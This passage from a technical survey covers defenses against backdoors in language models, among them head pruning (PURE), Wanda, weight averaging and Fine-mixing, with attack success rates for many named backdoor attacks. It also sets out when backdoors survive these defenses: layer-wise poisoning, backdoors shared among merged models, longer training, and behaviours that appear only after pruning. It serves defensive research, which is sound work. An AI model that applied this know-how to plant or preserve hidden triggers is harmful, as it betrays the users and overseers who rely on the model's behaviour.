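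PURE works without a clean partner model, but it requires plenty of clean data. Zhao and colleagues used 60,570 labelled sentences from SST-2 for training and 6,730 for ranking the heads. That is reasonable for a user who was going to fine-tune the model anyway, but much less so for someone who has a finished classifier and a few hundred examples. On their hardware, the method took roughly 2,000 seconds, about twice as long as ordinary fine-tuning, which took 1,040.

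### PURE's own results

The attacker in these experiments wants negative reviews to come out as positive. RIPPLe and LWP use the same rare words as BadNets but strengthen the backdoor against later fine-tuning, and LWP does so by poisoning every layer separately. StyleBkd rewrites the sentence in the style of the Bible. "Poisoned on SST-2" means that the attacker had the same dataset as the user, while "poisoned on IMDB" means that the attacker had to make do with other film reviews. All rows are for BERT:

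| Attack | ASR, ordinary fine-tuning | ASR, PURE | ASR, never-backdoored BERT | Clean accuracy, fine-tuning and PURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, poisoned on IMDB | 83.2% | 9.5% | 8.3% | 92.8%, 91.5% |
| BadNets, poisoned on SST-2 | 100.0% | 14.6% | 8.3% | 91.5%, 90.5% |
| RIPPLe, poisoned on SST-2 | 100.0% | 10.5% | 8.3% | 92.1%, 91.3% |
| LWP, poisoned on IMDB | 98.3% | 14.6% | 8.3% | 92.3%, 90.7% |
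| LWP, poisoned on SST-2 | 100.0% | 71.1% | 8.3% | 90.0%, 88.9% |
| HiddenKiller, poisoned on SST-2 | 41.7% | 34.5% | 25.5% | 91.9%, 91.6% |
| StyleBkd, poisoned on SST-2 | 35.4% | 29.5% | 17.8% | 92.3%, 91.7% |

PURE comes close to the benign baseline against BadNets and RIPPLe, and lowers accuracy by about a percentage point. LWP defeats PURE when the attacker has the user's data, and the same attack kept an attack success rate of 57.8% on RoBERTa and 76.2% on DistilBERT, two models related to BERT.

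The last two rows are harder to interpret. PURE leaves the ASR 9 to 12 points above the baseline, but part of that gap comes from PURE itself. When Zhao and colleagues applied it to a BERT with no backdoor, the ASR rose to 30.3% for HiddenKiller and 23.2% for StyleBkd, so the backdoor may account for only four to six points. However, most of the backdoor's effect had disappeared before PURE was applied. Fine-tuning with a higher learning rate gave ASRs of 33.4% and 28.2%, both slightly lower than PURE's.

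Zhao and colleagues also tested pruning and the attention penalty separately. Against BadNets poisoned on SST-2, pruning alone left an ASR of 46.5%, while the penalty alone left 14.3%, about the same as the full method. The results of pruning alone also varied widely between runs. Against BadNets poisoned on IMDB, it left an average ASR of 34.9% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 35.0 points. The LWP results are the strongest evidence for using both. With poison from Yelp reviews, pruning alone left 61.8%, the penalty alone left 53.5%, and the combination left 16.9%.

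So against simple rare-word triggers, PURE's effect comes mostly from its attention penalty, and pruning adds to it. Zhao and colleagues set the penalty's strength to 0.15 for rare-word attacks and 0.05 for the two attacks that rewrite sentences. They chose these values by clean accuracy, but a defender wouldn't know which kind of attack to expect. PURE did much worse in *Cut the Deadwood Out* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2024), where the pruned SST-2 classifier was only 50.9% accurate on clean text.

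### Other ways of ranking heads

Criteria other than variance might select better heads to prune. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2025) tests six criteria on BERT against the HiddenKiller and StyleBkd attacks. The introduction describes a defense that works without clean data, but in the experiments the defender uses a clean dataset to check accuracy and fine-tune, much as in PURE.

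Their most successful criterion against HiddenKiller scores each head $h$ in layer $l$ by how strongly the clean loss depends on its weights:

$$I_h^l = \sum_{\text{batches}} \left\lVert \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_{h,\text{key}}^l} \right\rVert_2$$

$W_{h,\text{key}}^l$ is the head's key weight matrix, which determines what the head can match against in each token. The method prunes the heads with the lowest scores. The reasoning resembles the argument for pruning dormant neurons, since a head that clean text hardly uses should have a small gradient.

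This left an ASR of 31.7% for HiddenKiller, while the other five criteria left between 33.6% and 37.5%. Removing heads at random and combining several of the resulting models gave 37.5%, about the same as removing the heads with the least variance in each layer or those with the least uncertainty (both 37.4%). For StyleBkd, the lowest ASR was 28.1%, from a reinforcement-learning agent that chose which heads to remove. Fine-tuning with a higher learning rate gave 28.2%.

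None of these results is close to the benign baselines of 25.5% and 17.8% that Zhao and colleagues measured. But the two papers describe their test sets differently, and results vary by a point or more between runs, so gaps of two or three points mean little. The random result is the most worrying because it suggests that these criteria carry little information about where the backdoor is.

### Wanda: scoring individual weights

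PURE is also limited to classifiers, because it measures attention to a classification token, which chatbots such as Llama don't have. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) uses PURE as a baseline for classifiers but not for text generation. Wanda works on any transformer and removes individual weights rather than heads. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu et al., 2023) introduced it to make large models smaller, not to remove backdoors.

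The obvious way to choose weights is to remove the smallest. This works poorly in large language models because a few of the internal signals are about 100 times larger than the rest, and a small weight on a huge signal matters a great deal. Wanda therefore multiplies the two:

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2$$

Wanda scores each weight as $|W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2$, where $W_{ij}$ connects input $j$ to output $i$ and $\lVert X_j \rVert_2$ is the overall size of input $j$ across a sample of ordinary text. For each output, it removes a set share of the weights, taking those with the lowest scores. Sun and colleagues needed only 128 passages of web text and no retraining.

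Suppose that an output has four inputs and the owner wants to remove half the weights. The numbers are illustrative:

| Input | Weight | Size of input on clean text | Wanda score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 10.0 | 1.00 | stays |
| B | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 | stays |
| C | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 | goes |
| D | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.30 | goes |

Removing the smallest weights would have deleted A and D, and with A the largest contribution on ordinary text. Wanda keeps it.

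Suppose a backdoor fires when one input contributes 4.5 to the output. If the trigger raises C from 0.2 to 5, C would contribute 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, but Wanda has cut that connection, so the backdoor fails. If the trigger instead raises B from 1 to 9, B contributes 0.5 × 9 = 4.5, and the backdoor works because Wanda keeps B's weight, which ordinary text uses. Wanda can also keep a connection whose input is usually small if the weight is large enough. If the attacker's training had made C's weight 3.0, C's score would be 0.6, above B's 0.5, and Wanda would keep C and delete B.

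Comparing weights within each output is also a problem for a defender, because every output loses the same share of its weights. An output that served only the backdoor would still keep the highest-scoring half of its weights.

Wanda largely preserves a model's general abilities. After it removed half the weights, Llama-2-7B's average score on seven general tests fell from 59.7% to 56.2%, and Llama-2-70B's fell from 67.1% to 67.0%. Removing the smallest weights instead lowered the 70B model's score to 60.9%. But Wanda selects weights to keep the model close to the original on ordinary text, and a model can match the original there and still have its backdoor. Pruning removes the backdoor only if it happens to sit in weights that clean text doesn't need. In 2025, researchers also showed that an attacker can plant a behaviour that stays hidden in the full model and appears only after someone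 prunes it.

### Where backdoors sit in generative models

Both methods would be more promising if backdoors in generative models sat in a few removable parts, as Yu and colleagues claim they do. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them poisoned, to plant three kinds of backdoor. One changed a news label, one gave a fixed refusal whenever the prompt began with "Current year: 2024", and one made the model comply with harmful requests. Simple classifiers trained on the hidden states distinguished triggered inputs from clean ones with 90% to 100% accuracy from the first layer onwards.

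To find the heads responsible, they recorded each head's average output on triggered inputs. They then ran clean inputs through the model, replaced one head's output with that average, and measured how far this pushed the model towards the attacker's answer. They identified the heads with a large effect as the backdoor heads. According to the abstract, zeroing about 3% of all heads reduced the ASR by over 90%.

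That figure doesn't hold for the fixed refusal. A LessWrong post, *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, quotes the original results for this backdoor and repeats the experiment on new prompts:

| Heads zeroed | Qwen, original ASR | Qwen, repeat | Llama-2, original ASR | Llama-2, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0% | 99.2% | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| 4 | 88.3% | 84.4% | 100.0% | 99.6% |
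| 16 | 82.4% | 84.8% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| 32 | 90.6% | 74.2% | 69.5% | 65.2% |

Thirty-two heads are about 3% of the heads in Llama-2-7B and 4% of those in the Qwen model. The original attack success rate for Qwen was higher with 32 heads removed than with 16, which is odd if each head on the list carries part of the backdoor. The 90% figure presumably comes from one of the other two backdoors.

Even these figures overstate the method's success, because the test counted only the exact sentence "I am sorry. I cannot help with that." After 32 heads were removed, 58 of Llama-2's 256 answers contained a variation of "We are sorry" instead. Another language model sorted the answers into good, strange, wrong and refused, and 280 of its labels were checked by hand. When all refusals were counted, the ASR for Llama-2 was about 99%.

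Qwen did recover some good answers, along with more wrong ones. But its answers to ordinary prompts began to worsen after only two heads were pruned, and both models started to refuse harmless requests. This is one person's test of one backdoor, so it is weak evidence about the other two, but a low ASR can hide this kind of failure.

Lin and colleagues found a concentrated backdoor using a different method. They poisoned a model through RLHF with the trigger "CalatheaOrnata", then forced individual heads to spread their attention evenly over the input, similar to what PURE's penalty encourages. The ASR fell most when the heads were in layers 5 and 11. They counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack, so nonsense from a broken model would also have counted. The drop therefore probably means the model had gone back to refusing.

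Both experiments needed triggered inputs to find the heads, so neither method is trigger-agnostic. They show that a defender who has the trigger may be able to weaken the backdoor by removing a few parts of the model. Without the trigger, the defender would have to find the same heads from clean text, and the BERT results give little reason to expect that to be easy.

The model may also need the backdoor heads. *Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studied the Gaperon models, whose developers inserted triggers during pretraining that make the model switch to another language. The paper used activation patching, which copies an internal signal from one run of the model into another to see whether the output changes. This method also requires the trigger. The paper found that the model assembled the trigger in its early layers, between 7.5% and 25% of the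 way through.

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* compared the heads that process the trigger with those that normally determine the output language. Their overlap was between 0.18 and 0.43 on the Jaccard index, which divides the number of heads on both lists by the number on either. For two lists of ten heads, that means three to six shared heads. Removing the trigger heads could therefore damage the model's ability to write in French, for example, when asked. Language switching is probably an extreme case, because the model can already do it without the backdoor. But fixed refusals and compliance with harmful requests also draw on behaviour that chat models already have.

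Researchers also disagree about how deep in the network backdoors sit. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that traced them to neurons in early layers. It also cites a 2025 comparison of clean and poisoned Qwen models that found them mainly in deeper layers, depending on how complex the trigger was. One of Chapagain and colleagues' six pruning criteria removes 20% of the heads in early layers and up to 80% in deep ones, on the assumption that deep layers are more vulnerable. In the Gaperon models, such a rule would remove the smallest share of heads from the layers where the trigger takes shape.

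## Averaging a suspect model with several related models

Pruning depends on finding the parts of a network that hold the backdoor, which is hard to do without the trigger. Averaging changes every weight, so it doesn't need that search. The defender collects other models that do the same job, averages each weight across them and the suspect, and uses the resulting model instead of the suspect. Researchers were already averaging models to improve accuracy when Arora and colleagues proposed using the method to remove backdoors. They called it a free lunch because it needs no retraining, clean data or knowledge of the attack. In their main tests, the averaged models lost very little accuracy.

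### The formula and the choice of partners

If the suspect model has weights $W_p$ and the $n-1$ partner models have weights $W_1, \dots, W_{n-1}$, the merged model has weights

$$W' = \frac{1}{n}\left(W_p + \sum_{k=1}^{n-1} W_k\right)$$

Arora and colleagues call this WAG, for weight average. Averaging only makes sense if a given weight has the same role in every model, so they require partners with the same architecture. They also require the same kind of output, so a sentiment classifier, for example, needs other sentiment classifiers as partners.

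A shared starting point probably matters as much. Two networks trained from different random weights can do the same job with their neurons in a different order, and averaging them would then mix unrelated neurons. Nearly all the partners Arora and colleagues used for BERT were fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model, bert-base-uncased. *From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026) describes earlier research on why this helps. Models that share the first part of their training often remain connected by a straight line in weight space. At each layer, the internal signals of a model on that line closely match a weighted mix of the two models' signals. Averaging the weights of such models is therefore roughly like averaging what they compute.

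### What averaging does to a backdoor

The weights of a fine-tuned model can be written as $W_k = W_0 + T_k + B_k$. Here $W_0$ is the shared pretrained model, $T_k$ is the change that comes from learning the task and $B_k$ is the change that comes from the backdoor. Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Vectors*, define $B_k$ as the weights of a backdoored model minus those of a clean model fine-tuned on the same task. Averaging gives

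$$W' = W_0 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_k T_k + \frac{1}{n}\sum_k B_k$$

All the models learned the same task, so their $T_k$ are similar and their average is about as strong as any one of them. The partners may have backdoors too, as long as these differ from the suspect's, because averaging then shrinks each backdoor to $1/n$ of its original size. When an input contains the suspect's trigger, the partners' backdoors should mostly stay inactive because their triggers are absent, so a backdoored partner can be almost as useful as a clean one.

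Li, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Defending against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching*, work this out for a network with two layers of weights, $W_1$ and $W_2$, and no nonlinear step between them. If fine-tuning changed the weights of models $i$ and $j$ by $\Delta W$, the backdoor part of their average is

$$B^{\text{wag}} = \tfrac{1}{2} W_2(\Delta W_1^i + \Delta W_1^j) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\Delta W_2^i + \Delta W_2^j) W_1$$

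This leaves out the products of two changes, which are much smaller. Each model's backdoor contributes half of what it did before.

Halving the backdoor does not halve the ASR, however, because a classifier turns a score into a label at a cutoff. Suppose that a classifier calls a review positive when its score is above zero, and that the trigger lowers the score by 12 points in the suspect model and has no effect in the partners. Five positive reviews have scores of 1.5, 2.5, 3.5, 4.5 and 5.5 without the trigger. If the merged model's score is the average of the individual scores, and the models agree on the clean reviews, the results are:

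| Models averaged | Effect of the trigger on the score | Reviews that turn negative | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −12 | 5 of 5 | 100% |
| 2 | −6 | 5 of 5 | 100% |
| 3 | −4 | 3 of 5 | 60% |
| 4 | −3 | 2 of 5 | 40% |
| 6 | −2 | 1 of 5 | 20% |

The first partner removes half of the backdoor but changes no predicted labels. Adding more partners then lowers the attack success rate quickly. Real networks aren't linear, so the numbers only illustrate the shape of the curve.

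Pawlak and colleagues found a similar pattern in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. As they added more of a backdoor's weight change to a clean model, the ASR rose sharply while clean accuracy stayed level. When one backdoored CLIP model was averaged with nine clean ones, the BadNets attack had an ASR of about 0.2% on CIFAR100 and 0.3% on ImageNet100, two sets of photographs with 100 classes each.

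Equal weights are a sensible default because giving the suspect model a smaller share would weaken its backdoor further but strengthen any backdoor in the other models. *BadJudge* (2025), which studies backdoors in language models that grade other models' answers, merged two poisoned models with equal weights for a similar reason.

### Results on film reviews

Arora and colleagues ran their main experiments on their five backdoored SST-2 classifiers, one for each attack, with 20% of the training data poisoned. The five attacks aimed at the same label and differed only in their triggers. The researchers averaged each backdoored model with one benign model, then averaged the five backdoored models together, and finally added the benign model to those five. The table gives the ASR in each case:

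| Attack | No defense | One benign partner | Five backdoored models | Five backdoored and one benign | Never-poisoned BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100.0% | 59.3% | 17.3% | 12.7% | 8.6% |
| InsertSent | 100.0% | 34.7% | 4.0% | 3.9% | 3.8% |
| Syntactic | 95.7% | 38.5% | 20.6% | 19.2% | 16.8% |
| LWS | 97.9% | 66.1% | 37.2% | 32.0% | 21.5% |
| BITE | 81.5% | 58.0% | 48.6% | 47.5% | 41.4% |

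Clean accuracy was between 92.7% and 93.1% in every merge, compared with an average of 92.4% for the backdoored models. Merging five backdoored models worked much better than merging one backdoored model with a benign one, so in this experiment the number of models mattered more than whether they were clean.

The figures are also consistent with the idea that ASR doesn't fall in proportion to the backdoor's size. The undefended BadNets model's ASR was 91.4 points above the benign baseline. Merging it with one benign model left 55% of that excess, slightly more than the half of the backdoor that remains in the weights. Averaging six models left about 17% of the backdoor but under 5% of the excess ASR. For InsertSent, merging with one benign model left 32% of the excess, and the six-model merge left almost none.

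BITE has the highest remaining ASR, mostly because its baseline is high. The six-model merge brought its ASR to within 6.1 points of a never-poisoned model's. The LWS backdoor was harder to remove, with an ASR that remained 10.5 points from its baseline. LWS replaces ordinary words with synonyms throughout the sentence, so its backdoor may overlap more with what the models learned for the task.

The share of poisoned training data made little difference to the merged model's ASR. Against LWS, that ASR was 26.8% with 1% of the data poisoned and 32.0% with 20% poisoned, while the undefended model's ASR rose from 81.2% to 97.9%. Against BITE at 1%, averaging lowered the ASR by only 6.8 points, but the undefended ASR was about 51%, so there were only about nine points to remove.

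Larger models gave similar results. Arora and colleagues repeated the SST-2 tests on RoBERTa-large, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, fine-tuning the last two with LoRA, which saves compute by training only small additions to frozen weights. Averaging reduced the ASR to 8.1%, 7.0% and 5.0% respectively for BadNets, and to 22.1%, 20.7% and 20.7% for LWS. Li and colleagues later tested a never-poisoned RoBERTa-large on different SST-2 sentences and found an ASR of 4.1% for BadNets and 12.8% for LWS. If those baselines apply here, LWS was again the attack that averaging removed least well.

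### Partners trained on other data

The six models in the main test all learned from SST-2, apart from the poison. A defender who downloads a classifier may know what it does without knowing what data it learned from. Arora and colleagues therefore averaged the backdoored SST-2 models with benign models that they had trained on IMDB film reviews, Yelp business reviews or Amazon product reviews:

| Partners | BadNets | InsertSent | Syntactic | LWS | BITE |
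|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 99.5% | 99.4% | 83.9% | 89.9% | 64.3% |
| Yelp | 84.8% | 72.9% | 71.2% | 82.3% | 57.6% |
| Amazon | 78.0% | 23.9% | 55.6% | 68.8% | 52.2% |
| IMDB and Yelp | 53.8% | 30.5% | 46.0% | 62.0% | 50.5% |
| Yelp and Amazon | 22.3% | 6.2% | 35.6% | 44.7% | 45.9% |
| IMDB, Yelp and Amazon | 13.1% | 5.1% | 30.1% | 36.9% | 42.9% |
| None (never-poisoned BERT) | 8.6% | 3.8% | 16.8% | 21.5% | 41.4% |

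A single IMDB partner did almost nothing against BadNets and InsertSent, even though IMDB and SST-2 both contain film reviews. An Amazon partner cut InsertSent to 23.9%, compared with 34.7% for an SST-2 partner. Each of these merges halves the backdoor in the weights, so $1/n$ can't explain the differences. The partner's own score on the triggered sentence probably also matters. In the toy example, a partner can outweigh the halved backdoor if it strongly favours the correct label, but not if it gives both labels similar scores on short SST-2 sentences. Arora and colleagues don't test this explanation, and their results give a defender no way to pick the Amazon model over the IMDB one in advance.

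With all three partners, BadNets, InsertSent and BITE came within five points of the benign baseline. The syntactic attack was still 13.3 points above it, and LWS was 15.4 points above. Clean accuracy was about 91%, roughly 1.5 points lower than without a defense.

In a more realistic test, Arora and colleagues took eight sentiment models from Hugging Face that other people had fine-tuned from the same BERT model. Judging by their names, some were trained on tweets and one on poems. They averaged a backdoored SST-2 model with each of the 28 possible pairs of these models. The ASR was substantially lower than the undefended model's, and for BITE it came close to the baseline.

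### A suspect that trained for longer

Training length also affects the result when only two models are averaged. Arora and colleagues trained benign and backdoored models for three, six and nine epochs, or passes through the data, and averaged them in pairs. A suspect trained for nine epochs and a partner trained for three gave an ASR of 67.3%, much higher than the other combinations. This exceeds 58.3%, the highest benign baseline for any attack on their four datasets. A likely reason is that longer training makes the backdoor's weight change larger, so half of it is still enough to control the label. Attackers could exploit this weakness because they can choose how long to train.

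They then tested six-model merges in which each model had trained for three, six or nine epochs, trying a random 200 of the 729 possible combinations. The ASR varied but stayed far below that of the undefended models, so they concluded that the defense doesn't depend on training length. The evidence supports this for merges of six models but not for pairs.

### Other datasets and other ways of merging

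Averaging gives every model an equal say over every weight. Arora and colleagues also tried two methods that don't. Fisher merging gives a model more say over the weights that matter most to its predictions:

$$W'_j = \frac{\sum_k F_{k,j}\, W_{k,j}}{\sum_k F_{k,j}}$$

where $W_{k,j}$ is weight $j$ in model $k$, and $F_{k,j}$ is its Fisher information, a measure of how strongly the model's predictions change when that weight changes. Estimating it takes data, which plain averaging doesn't need.

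TIES works on task vectors, the differences between each fine-tuned model and the pretrained model it started from. It first discards each model's small changes. For each weight, it then picks the direction, up or down, with the larger total change across the models, and averages only the changes in that direction. This could preserve a backdoor. Suppose the suspect changed a weight by −0.6 and two partners each changed it by +0.1. Plain averaging gives −0.13, but TIES may discard the two small changes and put the suspect's full −0.6 into the merged model.

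The table shows the ASR of the six-model merge on each dataset, averaged over the five attacks. In QNLI, the model decides whether a passage contains the answer to a question, and the attacker wants it to answer yes.

| Dataset | No defense | Plain average | Fisher | TIES | Never-poisoned BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 95.0% | 23.1% | 23.5% | 22.8% | 18.4% |
| OLID | 96.8% | 50.5% | 53.3% | 47.2% | 42.4% |
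| AG News | 91.0% | 2.8% | 3.2% | 3.3% | 2.1% |
| QNLI | 98.9% | 26.5% | 29.1% | 25.7% | 15.4% |

The three methods gave similar results, with TIES slightly ahead on three of the four datasets. But with partners from IMDB, Yelp and Amazon, TIES was worse than plain averaging, possibly because the partners' changes agree less with one another and the suspect's own changes survive more often. Arora and colleagues don't investigate the cause, and they use plain averaging for everything else.

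The merged model's ASR was further above that of a never-poisoned model on QNLI (11.1 points) than on OLID (8.1 points), even though OLID had the highest raw ASR, about twice that on QNLI. The merged model gave the attacker's label to half of the triggered OLID tweets, but a never-poisoned model does so 42.4% of the time. The largest gaps on individual attacks were also on QNLI, at 17.5 points for LWS and 17.2 for InsertSent. On OLID, InsertSent was 16.0 points above its baseline and the other attacks were between 5 and 8. Clean accuracy rose by a point on OLID and fell by 0.6 points on QNLI.

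Arora and colleagues also compared averaging with four defenses that don't repair a finished model. Averaging had the lowest average ASR on SST-2 and AG News. DAN, which uses the model's internal signals to filter out suspicious inputs, did better on OLID, with 27.2%, and on QNLI, with 3.2%. Averaging's ASR was 23 points higher on both, though Arora and colleagues describe it as close behind DAN. DAN can go below the benign baseline because it rejects triggered inputs instead of classifying them. In these tests it was also told how many of the inputs were poisoned, which a real defender wouldn't know.

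### Models that generate text

Arora and colleagues ran three smaller tests on instruction-tuned language models, each time averaging one backdoored model with one benign model.

In one test, a trigger phrase made the model label texts as positive. Averaging reduced the ASR from 92% to 18%, compared with 15% for the benign model. A second test used models poisoned with AutoPoison to mention McDonald's in their answers. Averaging reduced the share of answers that did so from 3.4% to 0.2%, compared with 0.1% for the benign model. This test provides little evidence because the backdoor had only a small effect before averaging.

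The researchers also tested models from the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition to find hidden triggers in language models. These models produced a fixed harmful string 98.5% of the time when given the trigger. Averaging reduced this to 2.0%, and the benign model never produced the string. The result was the same for three ways of choosing the output words.

Arora and colleagues also tested these models' general abilities on WinoGrande (working out which of two things a word in a sentence refers to), PIQA (everyday physical reasoning), LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) and ARC-Easy (school science questions).

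| Test | Benign model | Backdoored model | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 56.4% | 54.9% | 55.7% |
| PIQA | 72.5% | 67.4% | 70.4% |
| LAMBADA | 61.8% | 50.0% | 55.5% |
| ARC-Easy | 57.0% | 45.3% | 53.0% |

The merged model scored within two points of the midpoint on all four tests, but its ASR was far from the midpoint of 49%. Producing a fixed string is probably fragile, because every word has to be right. If a weakened backdoor still got each of 20 words right 80% of the time, the whole string would appear in about 1% of answers. A backdoor that changes an answer's tone or makes the model comply with harmful requests doesn't depend on exact wording, and Arora and colleagues didn't test one.

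The benign model had a lower ASR than the merged model in all three tests and better scores on all four ability tests, so a defender who knew it was benign should have used it instead of merging. Merging makes sense if the suspect model can do something that its partner can't, or if the defender doesn't know which of the models is clean, but the tests on language models didn't cover either case.

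### Partners with the same backdoor

The $1/n$ calculation holds only if the models have different backdoors. If $m$ of the $n$ models share one, $m/n$ of it survives. Merging six models, three of which share a backdoor, leaves half of it in place, as does merging one poisoned model with one clean model. Li and colleagues warn of this and call such attacks collusive, but models can share a backdoor without anyone colluding. Several people could fine-tune on the same poisoned public dataset and upload their models in good faith, and a defender looking for partners that do the same task would probably find them.

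An attacker can also exploit a weakness already in the shared pretrained model. Every clean model in the average inherits it, so averaging dilutes it much less. In the tests by Pawlak and colleagues where the ASR of BadNets fell to about 0.2%, an attack of this kind kept an ASR of 27.3% on CIFAR100 and 84.0% on ImageNet100. They tested only image classification, so their results don't show whether the same holds for language models.

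Arora and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested mostly backdoors that came from poisoned data, although averaging worked against RIPPLe, which poisons the weights of a pretrained model before the user fine-tunes it. They have no theory to predict how many partner models are enough for a given attack, or whether some partners remove backdoors especially well. Li and colleagues, who include four of the same researchers, say three to six models are usually needed. Finding that many is easy for an English sentiment classifier built on BERT, but a company whose chatbot was fine-tuned on its own documents may find no related model except the base model.

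## Mixing a suspect model with one clean model

A defender who can't find several related models often still has the base model. Fine-mixing puts base-model weights directly into the suspect model, while Lethe first trains the base model on a little clean data and then merges the result with the suspect model. Both defenses assume that the base model has no backdoor.

The two differ in whether the partner knows the task. As in the last section, write the suspect model's weights as $W_0 + T + B$, where $W_0$ is the base model, $T$ the change from learning the task and $B$ the change from the backdoor. Mixing in the base model until a share $s$ of the suspect's changes remains gives roughly

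$$W_0 + sT + sB$$

so the task shrinks as fast as the backdoor, and the defender has to teach it again. A clean partner that has learned the task, with weights $W_0 + T'$, gives

$$W_0 + sT + (1-s)T' + sB$$

Here the partner fills in the lost part of the task and only the backdoor shrinks.

### Fine-mixing: the pretrained model as the partner

Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-mixing*, worked with BERT classifiers. Their defender downloads a classifier that someone else fine-tuned, suspects a backdoor, and has 64 clean labelled examples. Pretrained BERT is available from its developer. The mixed weights are

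$$w^{\text{Mix}} = w^{\text{Pre}} \odot (1-m) + w^{B} \odot m$$

where $w^{\text{Pre}}$ are the pretrained weights, $w^B$ the suspect's weights, and $m$ a random list of zeros and ones with one entry per weight. The share of ones, $\rho$, is the share of the suspect's weights that survive. The defense runs as follows:

1. Pick a value of $\rho$, keep that share of the suspect's weights at random, and reset all the others to their pretrained values.
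2. Fine-tune the mixture on the 64 clean examples for 640 steps.
3. Measure clean accuracy. Start from $\rho = 0$ and raise it until accuracy passes a set threshold.

The defender stops at the first acceptable value because a smaller $\rho$ leaves less of the backdoor. On SST-2, a BERT trained on all the clean data reaches 92.3% accuracy, and Zhang and colleagues set the threshold at 89%. This threshold led to values of $\rho$ between 0.1 and 0.3, which reset 70% to 90% of the weights.

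The mixed model needs fine-tuning. At a $\rho$ of about 0.3, mixing alone removed the backdoor but also greatly reduced accuracy, as the formula for an untrained partner suggests. Fine-tuning the suspect model on the same 64 sentences without mixing left the ASR at 100%. The suspect model was still useful, because a fresh BERT trained on only those 64 sentences reached 76.1% accuracy, compared with 89.5% for the mixture.

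Zhang and colleagues also tried keeping the weights that had changed most since pretraining, instead of a random selection. This recovered accuracy at a lower $\rho$ but left an average ASR of 25.4% on SST-2, against 16.6% for random selection. They suggest that the selective version works only when $\rho$ is between about 0.01 and 0.05, a narrow range that a search can easily miss.

#### Cleaning the word embeddings

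Some attacks change only the embedding of the trigger word, the list of numbers that represents the word when it enters the model. Clean fine-tuning can't repair a rare trigger word that never occurs in the clean sentences. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a step called E-PUR, which gives each word $i$ the score

$$\frac{\lVert \delta_i \rVert_2}{\log \max(f_i, 20)}$$

where $\delta_i$ is the difference between the word's embedding in the suspect model and in pretrained BERT, and $f_i$ is how often the word occurs in ordinary text. Common words move more in normal training because the model sees them more often, and the division corrects for that. A trigger word is rare in ordinary text but frequent in the poisoned data, so it has moved too far for its frequency. In one poisoned model the trigger word scored 0.44, and other words scored below 0.1. E-PUR resets the 200 words with the highest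 scores.

Against an attack that changes only the trigger word's embedding, Fine-mixing left an ASR of 44.6% without E-PUR and 14.3% with it. E-PUR looks for individual words, so it relies on an assumption about the trigger that the mixing step doesn't make.

#### Results

The first three rows below are averages over seven backdoors triggered by a rare word or a fixed sentence. The QQP task is to decide whether two Quora questions mean the same thing.

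| Task | Backdoor | Clean examples | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Average of seven | 64 | 100.0% | 16.6% | 91.7%, 89.5% |
| IMDB | Average of seven | 64 | 100.0% | 17.9% | 93.3%, 91.6% |
| Amazon | Average of seven | 64 | 100.0% | 12.0% | 95.5%, 93.6% |
| SST-2 | Syntactic | 64 | 97.5% | 22.1% | 91.5%, 89.2% |
| QQP | Fixed sentence | 64 | 100.0% | 88.7% | 89.7%, 82.4% |
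| QQP | Fixed sentence | 512 | 100.0% | 37.8% | 89.7%, 80.3% |
| QNLI | Fixed sentence | 64 | 100.0% | 86.0% | 90.5%, 84.3% |
| QNLI | Fixed sentence | 512 | 100.0% | 21.9% | 90.5%, 80.3% |

Fine-mixing did well on sentiment. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure a benign baseline, but Arora and colleagues found that never-poisoned BERT had an ASR on SST-2 of 8.6% for rare-word triggers and 16.8% for the syntactic attack. By that rough standard, Fine-mixing came within about six points of a clean model on both. The IMDB average includes one failure, a rare-word backdoor that kept an ASR of 66.2% while the other six fell to between 7% and 19%.

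Results were much worse on sentence-pair tasks. Zhang and colleagues lowered the accuracy threshold to 80% for these tasks, because at 85% the ASR stayed high for every defense they tried. Even so, the fixed-sentence backdoors in the table remained almost intact after the defense used 64 clean examples. In these cases the attacker had trained on poisoned data from the start instead of adding the backdoor to a finished clean classifier, which generally made the backdoor harder to remove. On QNLI, the ASR stayed above 70% at every value of $\rho$. Zhang and colleagues think that the suspect model was in a region of weight space where every accurate model also had the backdoor, and that 64 examples were too few to move it out.

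The method also needs more clean data than the 64 labelled sentences, because Zhang and colleagues chose $\rho$ by checking accuracy on a separate clean validation set.

They also tested an attacker who expects E-PUR and keeps the trigger word's embedding from moving far. Fine-mixing chooses which weights to keep at random, so the attacker can't plan for the choice. It left an ASR of 21.9% on SST-2 and 32.5% on QNLI, while the version that keeps the most-changed weights left about 60% on both.

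### Lethe: a clean partner trained on a little data

Lethe applies the second formula to generative language models. Chen and colleagues designed it for a user who pays an outside firm to fine-tune a base model. The user still has the base model and the training data but lacks the resources to repeat the full fine-tuning. An earlier version of the idea appeared in 2024 in *Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models*, which describes the clean model as a "conflict model".

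The defense has two parts. The first changes the weights:

1. Take about 10% of the clean training data. For Emotion, a set of tweets that the model sorts into six emotions, that is 1,600 tweets.
2. Fine-tune the base model on this data with LoRA.
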